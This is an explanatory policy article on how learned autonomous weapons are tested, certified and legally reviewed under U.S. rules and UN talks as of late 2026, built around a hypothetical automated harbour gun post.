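Directive 3000.09 also requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. The results have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. The directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so the people who approve the weapon have to decide what is sufficient.

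Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" (equipment) to protect staffed installations from sudden attacks. If an operator watches the guard post and can stop it, a navy might argue that a boat is equipment and skip the reviews, even though the boat has a crew. The testing duties would still apply.

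Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The directive also doesn't cover science and technology work, so research on a learned policy can continue for a long time before the first senior review.

The September 2025 guidebook from the U.S. Department of Defense gives testers more practical advice, though it is not binding. It lists test coverage among 13 challenges and warns that the performance of black-box components in untested scenarios is unknown. Its methods for a test strategy include formal verification, adversarial testing and post-acceptance testing, which continues after the armed forces have taken delivery. The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, runtime monitoring and task-based certification.

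Post-acceptance testing would be especially useful for the guard post, because it can reveal changes in traffic that nobody could have tested for in advance. The guidebook also notes that when no person controls a system, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. An officer who switches on the post therefore relies heavily on an argument that other people wrote.

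### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. States review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results.

A legal review may not test the last-resort constraint. The law of armed conflict has no agreed rule that force must be a last resort, so a guard post that fired on enemy boats without warning could pass a review for use in war. The same post might not pass if it guarded a harbour in peacetime, because Article 36 also covers other international law that binds the state.

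Lawyers also need to know what the weapon will do. They can learn most of this from a rifle's design but very little from a network's. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An assurance case can help if the lawyers read its assumptions as well as its conclusion.

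### When a certificate lapses

Under Directive 3000.09, changes made after initial operational testing require further verification and testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. This includes changes that come from machine learning. How much of an assurance case developers have to redo depends on the change:

| Change | Still valid | Needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
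| Retrained network | Proofs of the monitor and barrier | Network proof, search and trial count |
| New camera or tracker | Network proof over the same numerical ranges | Detection range, tracking errors, novelty detector and trials |
| New monitor code | Network proof | Monitor proof and trials of the whole system |
| Second harbour, same equipment | Proofs, if their assumptions hold there | Detection range, boat speeds, response times and trials |
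| Wartime blackout | Proofs about timing | The meaning of a boat without lights, and trials |

Verifiers can often recheck a small network in seconds, but the trials take 300 days. If developers update the policy every week, each version encounters only about 70 boats. Even with no violations in 70 encounters, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 4%. The developers have to update less often, find a justified way to carry over evidence from earlier versions, or rely on the monitor. For systems that keep learning, Tate and colleagues recommend periodic recertification and suggest that testing may never end.

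In the last two rows of the table, no engineer has changed anything in the weapon, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would miss both cases.

### American rules in late 2026

Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest version of Directive 3000.09 to January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon seems not to have announced a new version by early December, so it is unclear whether it missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. An unpublished update is plausible, because NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly.

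The memorandum orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, two demands that can conflict. It defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding for a learned policy because a proof or a trial count covers only the conditions in its assumptions. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard test methods, which will affect how much the definition requires in practice.

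Another provision requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. If the guard post's supplier could change the weights through a remote software update, the navy might be running a policy that nobody had certified.

Congress may put the review process into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would do so and add testing criteria and a central record of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered weapons would have to record how they select targets and let operators supervise them and intervene. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

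The committee's text incorporates substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would forbid fielding an autonomous weapon until the Pentagon's director of operational testing had certified it. Before certification, an independent team would have to attack the system under realistic jamming and spoofing. The bill would also require retesting after a significant software update or a change in operational environment. The move to another harbour would count as a change in environment, and arguably so would the blackout.

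The bill requires certification only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision, so a navy could avoid it by assigning an operator to the guard post. The bill also calls for manual control when a system is jammed. This helps an operator standing beside the gun, but jamming may cut off one who is elsewhere.

None of this was law in mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that the House had passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212, while the committee's bill had stalled in the Senate after a procedural vote failed in July. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills will expire if Congress does not enact a final version before January 3, 2027.

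### Reusing earlier safety reviews

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on September 28, 2026 to speed up approval of systems that stop drones. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reported that a corrected version followed in November. The memorandum shows how the Pentagon might approve other weapons, though it doesn't apply to the guard post, which stops boats.

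The memorandum tells the armed services to rely on an earlier safety review of the same weapon, set up and used in the same way, unless "a material change creates a new risk". Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, according to the Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Approvers must also use relevant earlier test data and consider interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. They must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

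Reusing a review makes sense when the hazard lies in the equipment. If one base has established that a launcher doesn't explode in storage, a second base gains little by repeating the work. But a learned policy's error rate depends on its inputs. The armed patrol vehicle that misjudged 0.29% of people on the test range would misjudge 1.81% in the town, with the same weights and the same task. The rule would require a new review only if reviewers counted the new mix of people as a material change. They could settle this in advance by listing the assumptions behind each approval and treating a breach of any of them as material.

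### The United Nations talks

International rules are further off. States negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

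The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

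The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. A treaty would have to define "unpredictable" carefully. The guard post's frozen network is predictable in the sense that it always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can predict which unfamiliar boat it will misjudge, and this second kind of predictability is the one that matters to a fishing crew. A workable test might be whether a state can name the conditions in which it has evidence about the weapon, and whether anything keeps the weapon within those conditions.

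### Speed or fuller testing

Supporters of faster approval point out that delay can also kill people. Ukraine and Iran have shown how quickly drones can change a war, and an installation waiting for a safety review has to rely on the protection it already has. The revised targeting doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that Directive 3000.09 needs updating because of new capabilities, the threat and lessons from Iran. Michael also testified, according to Military Times, that policy should account for different levels of risk. That is reasonable, since a machine that clears mines does not need the same evidence as one that fires on boats.

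Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would protect troops, allies and civilians under a rapid revision of the directive, and warned against shorter testing and weaker safeguards, according to his office. The XQ-58A flight tests support this concern, because a further hazard analysis found 50 safety-critical issues after the mandatory safety processes were complete.

Suppose the harbour at the guard post faces one serious attack every 1,000 days. If the navy unlocks the gun after 30 days of clean trials instead of 300, it avoids 270 days of delay, in which it would expect 0.27 attacks. But the 300 clean encounters in those 30 days support an upper bound no tighter than 1% on the violation rate, which would allow as many as 27 violations over the next 2,700 encounters. The true number could be far lower, and one attack might kill more people than several wrongful shots. The navy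 therefore can't decide from this calculation alone, but the calculation shows what each side has to estimate.

A limited licence avoids part of the conflict between approving a weapon quickly and testing it thoroughly. An automated gun post in a fishing harbour, for example, can start warning boats and alerting guards at once, while its gun stays locked and the shots it proposes count as trials. An attack that only gunfire could stop would still succeed, so the case for fast approval is strongest where attacks are frequent and civilians are absent. A counter-drone system on a remote base comes closer to those conditions than the harbour gun does.

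Who does the testing also matters. The Senate bill would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know the weapons well but would report to the people who want to use them.

The Pentagon would need more testers to approve weapons faster without testing them less. Its budget request would instead cut the office of its director of operational testing by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. A separate Pentagon group that helps teach project teams the department's rules for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ.
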